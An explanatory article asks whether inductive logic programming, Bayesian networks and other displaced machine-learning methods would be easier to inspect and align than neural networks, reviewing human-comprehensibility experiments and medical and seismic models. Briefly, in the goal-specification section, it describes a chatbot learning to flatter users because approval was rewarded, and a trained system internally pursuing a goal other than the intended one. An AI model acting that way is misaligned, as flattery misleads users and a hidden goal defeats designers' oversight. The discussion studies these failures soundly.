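# Would the machine learning methods that deep learning displaced have been easier to align?

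## The methods that were set aside, and what "easier to align" would mean

In machine learning, a program works out how to do a task from data instead of following steps that a person wrote. To make a spam filter, for instance, a developer collects messages that people have already sorted and runs a learning procedure, which searches for a pattern that reproduces the sorting and also holds for new messages. The pattern may be a list of rules, a table of probabilities, a store of old examples, or a few billion numbers with no stated meaning. Since the early 2010s, the last form has replaced the others almost everywhere, and some researchers think systems built on the other forms would have been easier to check and steer.

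Those numbers are the weights of a neural network. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and the weight on each connection sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, whenever the output is wrong, gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody decides what each unit should stand for. In a network for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training might lead the first layers to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers to combine these into faces or objects. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. A language model is a large neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions.

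Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. According to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute, such definitions are awkward because scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading models have. In practice, most alignment researchers therefore try only to make systems behave as intended. The goal of a 1990s chess program, by contrast, is written in its code, where anyone can read it, and this is a large part of the older methods' appeal.

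### Four approaches that deep learning displaced

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules from examples. The user supplies background facts, such as who is whose parent, along with positive and negative examples of another relation, such as pairs of people who are and are not grandparent and grandchild. The program then searches for rules that, together with the background facts, entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In this case it would return a rule like "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z". The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton named the field in 1991. It grew through the 1990s and has since remained a small specialty.

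A probabilistic graphical model is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities (whether a patient smokes, has lung cancer, has a shadow on the X-ray) and whose links show which quantities depend directly on each other. In the best-known kind, the Bayesian network, the links have a direction, and each node has probabilities for its possible values that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Someone can enter an observation and use the rules of probability to update the odds for everything else. Judea Pearl's work in the 1980s brought these models into AI, and they were a leading way of handling uncertainty through the 1990s and 2000s. Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* lists Bayesian networks as one of a series of fashions, after expert systems (programs of hand-written rules) and before support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting data into classes.

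Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting its solution. For example, a help-desk system matches a complaint about a printer against old complaints and proposes the repair that worked before, adjusted for the different machine. The approach grew out of Roger Schank's research on memory at Yale in the early 1980s. By the 1990s it was used in commercial help desks and in experiments in legal reasoning, but it then became less central to the field.

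A neuro-symbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Jiayuan Mao's robotics research, described in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, uses a neural network to recognise the objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they relate, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Such hybrids date back at least to the early 1990s. They were never dominant, so "displaced" fits them least well. Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland counted academic papers on them and found that interest climbed steeply from about 2021. According to Scientific American, neural networks vastly outpaced symbolic methods as a whole in the early 2010s.

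Discussions of this history often fail to distinguish the four approaches from hand-written symbolic AI. The standard example of the latter is Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write out common sense in logic ("a daughter is a child") and that now holds more than 25 million such statements. The difference affects readability because a reader who wants to know why a rule is there can, at least in principle, ask the person who wrote it, whereas for a learned rule the reader has only the rule and the data.

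### Three senses of "inspectable"

Inspectability is how well a person can tell from a system's internals what it will do and why. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton divided this idea into parts and objected to the habit of calling simple models interpretable and deep neural networks uninterpretable.

Lipton's strictest sense is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. This can apply to a single decision or to the whole model. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of branches, while any single patient passes through only a dozen of them. A doctor could then easily follow one decision without understanding the tree as a whole.

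A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has a meaning. A node in a decision tree, for example, might be labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150", which needs no further explanation. But Lipton warns against trusting such labels too far. In a simple model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted factors, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The label on the weight is clear in both cases, but a reader who took its sign to show whether vaccines raise or lower flu risk would be wrong in one of them.

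Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure rather than the model it produces. For linear models, researchers can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data not yet collected. Deep learning's training methods work very well in practice, but they come with no comparable guarantee that they will work on a new problem.

A model can be transparent in one of the three senses and not the others, and its size affects all three. Lipton argues that, because human attention is limited, rule systems, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable, and an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. People are not transparent in any of the three senses. They explain their decisions after the fact, and the explanation may not match the process that produced the decision. A language model's account of its own answer is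 the same kind of explanation, so it does not count as inspectability in the sense used here unless evidence from the model's internals supports it.

### Stating a goal and having the system pursue it

Goal specification means stating what a system should pursue in a form the system acts on. Getting the system to pursue that goal is a separate problem, and either can fail without the other. Singapore AISI describes this distinction in terms from safety engineering, where engineers specify the behaviour they want, validate that the specification captures what people need, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification.

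A chatbot that flatters its users is usually a failure of specification. Its developers rewarded user approval as a proxy for helpfulness, so the system learned to pander. Another kind of failure is possible however well the designers choose what to reward. Training a large system to maximise some quantity might yield a system that internally aims at something else. The *2018 Update* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on alignment, illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control.

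Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, leaves very little room for that second failure. The rules of chess define winning, and the program searched for moves that led there. Where the search had to stop before the end of the game, it used a score that its engineers had designed to stand in for victory. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book chapter, that the programmers could not predict Deep Blue's individual moves, or it would have played no better than they did, but they could still be confident that the moves were aimed at winning.

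The goal is much harder to state outside chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that a machine meant to act so that the consequences do not harm people must work out the consequences of what it does. A toaster cannot do this, because nothing in it represents what follows from heating bread or a cloth. The goal therefore requires a world model, the part of a system that represents how things are and what an action would lead to. Nobody can test such a machine in every situation it will meet, so an inspector has to try to verify what it is aiming at, which makes inspectability and goal specification depend on each other.

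### Who has thought other designs would be easier

The same chapter contains the most quoted short statement of the case for older methods. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage software rejects black applicants although nobody told it their race. If the software is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. A learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks is "much more transparent to programmer inspection", and an auditor might discover that it was using the addresses of people who had lived in mostly poor areas. The claim is plausible, but it rests on a textbook reference and a thought experiment. It is also quite narrow, since it concerns finding a fault in a lending program, and the auditor succeeds because the model has an input that somebody labelled "address".

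Yudkowsky had been more alarmed in 2008, warning that AI might end up with a stock of mature, powerful techniques, including neural networks, that nobody could use to build a safe system without redoing decades of work. The general preference for transparent methods is older. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) collects statements of it, including Margaret Boden's 1977 plea for programs that are "intelligible and explicit" and Julia Galliers's 1988 argument that a theory written as logical axioms can be examined because logic has precise semantics. On this basis, MIRI suggested that funders invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones clearer. It also raised doubts, noting for example that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network.

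Five years later, MIRI took up a version of the idea. It announced in 2018 that it was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed to be transparent and alignable from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. These foundations were meant to apply as broadly as gradient descent but not to compete with it on speed or efficiency, and MIRI did not expect them to classify cat pictures any time soon. The work was also meant to make parts of cognition transparent "without being GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for the symbolic tradition).

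In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the institute's director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Progress had been too slow for the time they thought remained, and Soares could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. The failure is weak evidence either way about whether ILP or Bayesian networks would have been easier to align. MIRI withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot diagnose what went wrong, and although its researchers believed that deep learning was close to unalignable, they looked for a new approach and never proposed to revive the old methods.

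Soares and Yudkowsky still hold that capable systems need not be opaque. The entry *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Deep Blue as superhuman at chess and completely understood, because people can open any piece of its code and see how it relates to the rest. This example shows that a system can be both strong at a task and readable. But Deep Blue was hand-coded and could not play checkers, so it is weak evidence about systems that learn, and even weaker evidence about systems that do many things.

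### Two comparisons and five premises

"Easier to align" can mean two things. The first is that the older systems, at the level of ability they reached, were easier to align than neural networks. The second is that people could more easily inspect and direct older systems if those systems were as capable as today's language models. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the other.

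Even at the level of ability the displaced methods reached, a fair comparison has to hold the task and the performance fixed and vary only the method. An ILP program with 200 rules is easier to read than a language model, but it also does far less. Small neural networks had some of the same advantage. When one malfunctioned in the 1980s, researchers would sometimes print all its weights on paper and study them until they found the trouble, according to another entry in the supplement, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*

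Nobody has built versions of the older systems as capable as today's systems, so the comparison at that level can't be tested directly. Evidence can only be indirect, from how readability changes as the older systems grow and from arguments about what any system that capable would have to contain. In 2013, MIRI granted that 200 logical rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but asked whether that would hold for 100,000 of each. At that size, one can at least query the network for the probability it assigns to a given statement, which a set of rules does not necessarily allow.

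Put in full, the argument for the older methods has five premises:

1. Their parts are readable. Someone who looks at a rule, a node or a stored case can tell what it does.
2. They stay readable when they are large.
3. Their symbols mean what their names say.
4. Designers can write a goal into them directly.
5. They could have become about as capable as the neural networks that replaced them.

The argument needs all five premises if it is about systems as capable as today's models, but it can do without the premises about size and eventual capability if it is about systems only as capable as the older ones were. People disagree about the premise about size because they dispute whether neural networks are opaque because of their "inscrutable matrices" or whether anything that has learned so much would be as hard to read.

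The premise about symbols deserves more attention than it gets. A logic specifies how a symbol such as "high risk" combines with other symbols, but not whether it corresponds to actual high risk. That correspondence is called the symbol's grounding. Lipton describes a model, built by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. "Risk" in that model meant risk given the care such patients usually got, so a hospital that used it to decide who needed care could have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Any goal defined with such a symbol contains the same error, so writing goals in directly is only as reliable as the grounding of the symbols used.

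Readability and capability are also in tension. If language models owe their abilities to the quantity of what they have absorbed, a rule-based or graphical system with the same abilities might have to hold a similar quantity, which would make it too long for anyone to read through.

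## Inductive logic programming: learned rules and how well people understand them

The premise about readable parts is the easiest of the five to test, and ILP is the best method to test it on. An ILP program produces a short text in a formal language, so a researcher can give someone the text and ask what follows from it. Groups at Imperial College London and the University of Bamberg have run such tests since 2016 on students, schoolchildren and online workers. People could use small sets of learned rules, but an explanation of a longer set made some of them worse at the task.

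### What the learner receives and returns

In the formal version of the ILP task, the background knowledge is a set B of facts and rules that the learner treats as true, and the positive and negative examples form the sets E⁺ and E⁻. The user also declares which predicates may appear in the rules. (A predicate is a named property or relation, such as father(X,Y).) This declaration fixes the hypothesis space H, the collection of rule sets that the learner may consider. The learner looks for a hypothesis h in H that meets two conditions:

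- B ∪ h ⊨ e for every e in E⁺
- B ∪ h ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if everything in B and h is true, e must be true as well. Real data contain mistakes, so newer systems relax these conditions. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) gives every hypothesis a numerical score and has the learner look for the one with the lowest score. The definition doesn't restrict the subject matter, and researchers have applied ILP to chemistry, games and ethical principles.

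Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, use a family tree of 17 people as background knowledge. It includes the facts father(jake,alice) and mother(alice,ted). Suppose a user wants a definition of "grandparent" and gives four positive examples from this tree: Jake and Ted, Matilda and Harry, Matilda and Ted, John and Sam. The negative examples are Jake and Alice, who are father and daughter, and Jake and Bob, who are great-grandfather and great-grandson. If only "father" and "mother" may appear in the conditions, the learner needs four rules:

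```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters are variables. In the first example, X is Jake, Z is Alice and Y is Ted. The conditions of the second rule then match the two facts above, so B and h entail that Jake is a grandparent of Ted. They do not entail that Jake is a grandparent of Alice, because that would require a child of Jake who is also a parent of Alice.

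Some ILP systems are also capable of predicate invention, which means introducing a predicate that the background knowledge lacks. In this case three rules are enough:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv1(X,Z), inv1(Z,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

The invented predicate inv1 means "parent". It saves more rules as the relation gets more distant: "great-grandparent" takes eight rules without inv1 and still only three with it, and in general a relation n generations deep takes 2ⁿ rules without it and three with it. But a reader can't tell what inv1 means from its name and has to work it out from its two rules. In a larger program, an invented predicate may not correspond to any word.

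### How Popper searches

There are usually far too many candidate rule sets to try one by one. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a system that uses each wrong guess to rule out others. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. In the generate stage, the system builds a hypothesis, which is a candidate rule set, that satisfies all the constraints collected so far. In the test stage, it runs the hypothesis on the examples. If the hypothesis fails, the system turns the failure into new constraints in the constrain stage, then generates again.

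Cropper and Morel illustrate this with the task of learning what "the last element of a list" means. In the positive examples, *a* is the last letter of "laura" and *e* is the last letter of "penelope". The negative examples are *m* for "emma" and *e* for "james". There are eight candidate programs.

Popper first tries the rule that a list's last element is its first. This covers neither positive example, so it is too specific. Adding conditions to a rule can't make it cover more cases, so Popper discards two untested candidates that add conditions to this rule. Next it tries the second element. This happens to fit both positive examples, since the second letter of "laura" is *a* and that of "penelope" is *e*. But it also makes *m* the last letter of "emma", so it is too general. Adding rules to a program can't make it cover fewer cases, so Popper discards two more candidates that contain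 this rule alongside another. The third attempt, which reverses the list and takes the first element, passes, so Popper has settled seven of the eight candidates with three tests.

The coincidence also shows why readable output is useful. If the user had left out "emma", Popper could have returned the second-element rule, which is as short as the correct one and fits the remaining examples. Anyone who read "drop the first element, then take the first of what is left" would notice the mistake. A neural network could learn the same wrong pattern from the same examples, and nobody could spot it by looking at any single weight.

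Cropper and Céline Hocquette added a combine stage between test and constrain in *Learning Logic Programs by Combining Programs* (2023). In the original loop, a rule that covers some of the positive examples and no negative ones counts as a failure. The newer version keeps such rules and looks for the smallest set of them that together covers all the positive examples. To learn "grandparent" without an invented predicate, Popper can find the four rules (father-of-father, father-of-mother and so on) separately and then join them, rather than generate the whole program at once.

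Popper returns the smallest program that fits the examples, where size is the number of statements in the rules. Small programs tend to generalise better and may also be easier to read. Cropper and Morel list among ILP's advantages that its hypotheses "can be read by humans", but did not test this on people.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states its hypotheses in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach a hypothesis to a person, who must then do better than someone who has studied only the training data.

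ILP meets the strong criterion almost by definition. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes scientific work as early as 1992 that used ILP to model how variants of the drug trimethoprim bind to an enzyme. But the strong criterion is easy to meet, since even fifty thousand rules that nobody can follow would count as symbolic. The ultra-strong criterion matters more for inspectability, and according to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented an attempt to meet it before theirs.

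To run such a test they needed a measure of understanding. They chose the average accuracy with which people, after briefly studying a program, apply it to new cases. This is close to what Lipton calls simulatability. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, later expressed the effect of an explanation as a difference:

E = C(explained) − C(unaided)

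Here C(explained) is the accuracy of people who studied an explanation of the learned rules, and C(unaided) is the accuracy of people who studied only the examples. E is positive if the explanation raised accuracy and negative if it lowered it.

### Family trees and invented chemistry

The first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues tested 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. All had taken at least one course in Prolog, the programming language in which the rules above are written. Each student studied definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, all under the label p, answered seven questions about each, and had to say what p meant. Some students saw the names "father" and "mother" in the rules' conditions, and others saw the meaningless q1 and q2. Two of each student's four definitions used an invented predicate for "parent".

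Public names made the definitions easier to understand. Students who worked out what a relation was also scored higher on the questions about it:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score (out of 7) | Mean score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

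Recognising a concept may make its rules easier to apply, but as Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge, students who were good at applying the rules may instead have found it easier to see what they meant. Some students had to name the relation before they answered the questions and others afterwards. Naming it first did not raise scores, which favours the second explanation.

There was only weak evidence that invented predicates helped. The one sign of a benefit was for great-grandparent, where the invention shortens the definition most, and only among students who saw meaningless names and did the naming last. The p-value was 0.09. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) "Ancestor" was the hardest relation, although its definition has only four rules, against eight for great-grandparent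 without the invention. It is hard because it is recursive. An ancestor's child may be an ancestor too, so the definition refers to itself. Minimising the length of a definition, as Popper does, therefore does not always minimise the reader's effort.

ILP's rules can use names that people already understand, but this advantage depends on someone supplying good names. "Father" and "mother" are readable because people put those words in the background knowledge. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example, somebody had labelled an input "address", which helped the auditor in a similar way. Without good names, a learned rule has the same logical form but is harder to understand.

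The form of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues cite a study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and others that compared unordered sets of rules with ordered lists, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. People described a class three times more accurately from the unordered set. The grandparent rules are unordered, so a reader can judge each one without looking at the rest.

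The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion with 43 Osnabrück students who had a good background in Prolog and logic. The researchers disguised the grandparent problem as made-up chemistry, in which the students had to learn when a reaction was "exothermic". One group of 22 saw the facts and some test results and tried to find the pattern themselves. Thirteen wrote down a rule, and only one got it right. The researchers left that student out of the averages, and the other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. These 21 then saw four rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned from the same test results, and their average on a matching set of questions rose to 5.24 (p < 0.001).

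This gain could partly reflect practice, since the students were taking a similar test for the second time. The other 21 participants help to rule that out, because they did an unrelated task first and saw the rules straight away. They scored 4.33, which was slightly but not significantly below the first group's second score of 5.24 (p = 0.119) and far above its first score of 1.76.

The result is solid but limited. The rules also defined the correct answers, so the experiment largely tested whether students could apply a definition they had been given. They mostly could, but even with training in logic and only four short rules to apply, they got between a quarter and well over a third of the questions wrong. The result also does not depend on a machine having learned the rules, because a person could have written the same four.

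### When an explanation makes people worse

Researchers knew long before these trials that a symbolic model could be too complicated to follow. As Ai and colleagues recount, chess experts struggled to understand decision trees that early programs had learned for endgames. A later ILP project on chess endgames capped each definition at about seven rules, give or take two, because psychologists had proposed that short-term memory holds about that many items. That cap was a rule of thumb, and the 2020 study was an attempt to measure where the limit lies.

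Ai and colleagues began with noughts and crosses, testing undergraduates at Imperial, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Explanations derived from learned rules had no consistent effect in any of the three groups. The researchers attributed this to the adults already playing too well to improve much and the pupils having more to take in than they could manage.

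They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and carry symbols for resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Every position matches one in the original game, but the layout hides the resemblance.

An ILP system called MIPlain learned how the first player can win. The researchers gave it predicates for making a move, for recognising a won board and for counting pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is still empty. In words, the learned rules are:

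- To win in one move, make the move that completes a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair. Once the opponent has blocked it, you must have a position that you can win in two.

Participants did not see the rules as code. The researchers translated them into English sentences and highlighted boards, with some adjustment by hand.

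Ninety people took part through Mechanical Turk. The main analysis covers the 58 whose starting performance was close to average, in two groups of 29. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and reflected versions of the first 15. During training, both groups saw which of two moves was correct, and one group also saw explanations.

The explanations made no difference for wins in one move. For wins in two, the group that had seen them did better afterwards than the group that had not (p = 0.028). For wins in three, the groups started with similar scores, but the scores of the group with explanations fell after training (p = 0.005). The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Because the study compared three kinds of position, it was more likely to produce a low p-value by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual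 threshold of 0.05 by three, giving about 0.017, and only the result showing harm meets that threshold. A separate sample of students in Bamberg, with seven people in one group and two in the other, was too small to support a conclusion.

To account for the pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is on the size of the rule set. They treat a human learner as someone searching through possible rule sets, much as an ILP system does. If each rule follows one of *m* templates, has at most *j* conditions and draws on *p* predicates, the number of possible sets of *n* rules is at most

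mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

In the Island Game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. After the test, participants described their strategies in writing, and the researchers judged from these descriptions that the online workers could handle two rules (1,024 possibilities) and the students four (about a million). The strategy for winning in three takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion possibilities. On this account, people who study an explanation beyond their limit learn only part of it, and the partial strategy leads them to worse moves than their own judgement would have.

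The second limit concerns the mental work of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by adding up the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step. A board, for example, counts as ten symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine places. They argue that an explanation can help only if using it takes less work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in two moves saves effort because counting pairs is easier than thinking through every reply the opponent could make. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort because it only restates the basic rule.

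The account fits the results but needs an independent test, because the figures of two and four rules came from the same experiment that the researchers used to confirm the limit. The formula also assumes that people search for rules roughly as an ILP system does, which the study did not establish. It is safer to rely on the finding that a seven-rule strategy, explained in English with pictures, left people worse off.

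In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without programming experience to merge two ordered rows of fruit, using only a balance scale, and to sort a jumbled row. Before collecting data, they used the second limit to predict that explaining the rules an ILP system had learned for merging would not improve people's merging, because following those rules took no less work than merging without them. They recruited 124 people and analysed results from 79. The explanations made no measurable difference to scores in either task, but with about 20 people in each of four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The order of teaching had a clearer effect than the explanations. People who learned to merge before they learned to sort were better at sorting (p = 0.001).

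### Language models as explainers

All the explanations in the game and sorting trials relied on experts to turn rules into sentences, which is slow and has to be redone for each new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate this work with language models. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, the one that divides the remaining suspects most evenly. An ILP system called Hopper learned this strategy in five steps. Two language models trained on computer code described the learned programs in plain English, and another model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models, two of which had also written explanations, then scored the automated explanations higher than the experts' templates from the game and sorting trials.

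The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed 144. Forty studied alone, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Participants then chose tests in circuits, in blocked water-pipe systems, and in searches for a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Among the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than both other groups. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so the result still needs to be confirmed in another study. The researchers suspect the expert explanations helped more because they stated the central decision rule briefly, while the models produced long, structured guides.

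The study also found that judges can rate an incorrect explanation highly. DeepSeek R1, working without help from the coding models, described a method that does not work for circuits in general, and the three judges still gave its explanation scores of 8, 6 and 9. The researchers had to check the best-rated explanations by hand before showing any to participants. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer such errors. But someone still has to compare a model's summary with the rules it describes, which ILP at least makes possible.

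### How far the trials support the premise

All the rules in these trials were correct. Participants had to learn and apply a good rule, whereas someone inspecting a system for safety has to notice a bad one. Popper's second-element rule suggests that a bad rule is easy to notice when it has two conditions and familiar terms, but none of the trials measured this. Unlike the participants, an inspector has more time and can keep the rules in view and run them on test cases. The limits of two and four rules may therefore underestimate what a professional inspector can handle.

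With those reservations, the premise that the parts are readable holds for ILP on a small scale. People can understand and use a handful of learned rules, as long as the predicates have meaningful names or the readers know some logic. In the Island Game, the limit for untrained people fell somewhere between the short rule for winning in two moves and the seven rules for winning in three.

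## Probabilistic graphical models: beliefs and assumptions laid out in a graph

Every learned rule in those trials held without exception, but much practical knowledge is less certain. A swollen lymph node sometimes means cancer, and wet ground often means rain. Probabilistic graphical models attach probabilities to such connections. They are said to be inspectable because each assumption has its own place in the model, where a reader can find it, dispute it and change it.

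### How a Bayesian network works

In a Bayesian network, a variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a table with a row of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

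A missing link stands for an assumption of independence. Someone who knows the values of a variable's parents can learn nothing more about that variable from any others, except those downstream of it. These assumptions make the model much smaller. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion possible combinations, but if none has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough to give the probability of every combination.

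Suppose it rains with probability 0.2 and a sprinkler is on with probability 0.3. The ground is wet if either occurs. The graph has an arrow from rain to wet ground and another from the sprinkler to wet ground. It has none between rain and the sprinkler, so the model treats them as independent, and their probabilities multiply:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | wet |
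| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | wet |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | wet |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | dry |

The three wet rows add up to 0.44. It rains in two of them, which add up to 0.20, so the probability of rain given wet ground is 0.20/0.44, or about 0.45. If someone then sees the sprinkler running, only the rows with 0.06 and 0.24 remain, and the probability of rain falls back to 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. The sprinkler fully accounts for the wet ground, so the wet ground is no longer evidence of rain. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The change follows from the arithmetic, whereas a rule such as "if the ground is wet, suspect rain" would need a separate exception for sprinklers.

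A reader who knows that the sprinkler has a rain sensor can see that the graph is wrong, because it has no arrow from rain to the sprinkler. They can fix it by drawing that arrow and replacing the sprinkler's single probability with two, say 0.05 when it rains and 0.3 when it does not. The other tables stay as they are. The probability of wet ground is still 0.44 and the probability of rain given wet ground is still 0.45, but the probability of rain given that the sprinkler is running is now 0.01/0.25 = 0.04.

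### Two medical networks

Pathfinder shows the same kind of repair in a working system. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes it as a program that helps surgical pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. It covered more than 60 diseases, and practising pathologists used a commercial version called Intellipath.

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compares two versions of the system. The simpler one assumed that, for a patient with a given disease, each observation was independent of all the others. The developers knew this was false, and in the fuller version they added links between observations that tend to occur together. According to course slides by the computer scientist Daphne Koller, the fuller network agreed with a panel of experts in 50 of 53 cases, and the simpler one in 47. A gap of three cases is too small to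 prove much. The slides also mention that the developers had earlier removed probabilities wrongly set to zero. Multiplying by zero rules a disease out however strong the other evidence is, but anyone who reads the table can find such an entry.

QMR-DT, a research network for internal medicine, was much larger. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* gives its size as 534 diseases, 4,040 findings (symptoms, signs and test results) and 40,740 links from diseases to findings. That is about ten diseases per finding, and a full table for a finding with ten parents would need 1,024 rows. Jaakkola and Jordan's *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* explains that the designers instead stored one number for each link, the probability that the disease would produce the finding on its own, and one for each finding, to cover causes outside the model. A finding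 is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it. If a patient has two diseases that cause a cough with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and nothing else could cause one, the probability of no cough is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

A doctor could check any of these numbers against experience. The doctor could also see that the graph has no links between diseases, which means the model assumes that having diabetes doesn't change the probability of kidney disease before any findings are entered. But nobody could work through a whole diagnosis by hand to see how QMR-DT reached it. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that exact calculation for a set of difficult cases would take an average of 50 years on the computers of the time.

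### Probabilistic programs

A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables. This is awkward for a seismologist, who does not know in advance how many earthquakes there were. It is also awkward when the same pattern repeats, because a network of burglar alarms in a thousand houses needs a thousand copies of the same tables. Probabilistic programs remove both limits. As Stuart Russell explains in *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015), the idea is to write an ordinary program that makes random choices and to treat it as a description of how the data could have come about. The rain and sprinkler network takes three lines:

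```
rain = flip(0.2)
sprinkler = flip(0.3)
wet = rain or sprinkler
```

The probability of each possible run of the program is the product of the probabilities of the random choices in it. To answer a question, the system considers only the runs that match the evidence. In Russell's example, a program rolls three dice, and the question is how likely the second die is to be even if the total is 13. There are 21 equally likely ways to roll 13, and the second die is even in 12 of them, so the probability is 12/21, or about 0.57. Programs can also contain loops and create a random number of objects, such as earthquakes, each with its own properties.

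NET-VISA, which helps monitor the treaty banning nuclear tests, grew out of such a program. About 120 seismic stations send in detections, up to 90% of which are false, and the software has to work out which earthquakes or explosions produced the rest. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes a model whose parts are statements about seismology. Events occur an average of 4.6 times an hour, and become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Each event can send out 14 kinds of wave, and a station's chance of detecting each kind depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. The researchers wrote this structure themselves and estimated its numbers from past records.

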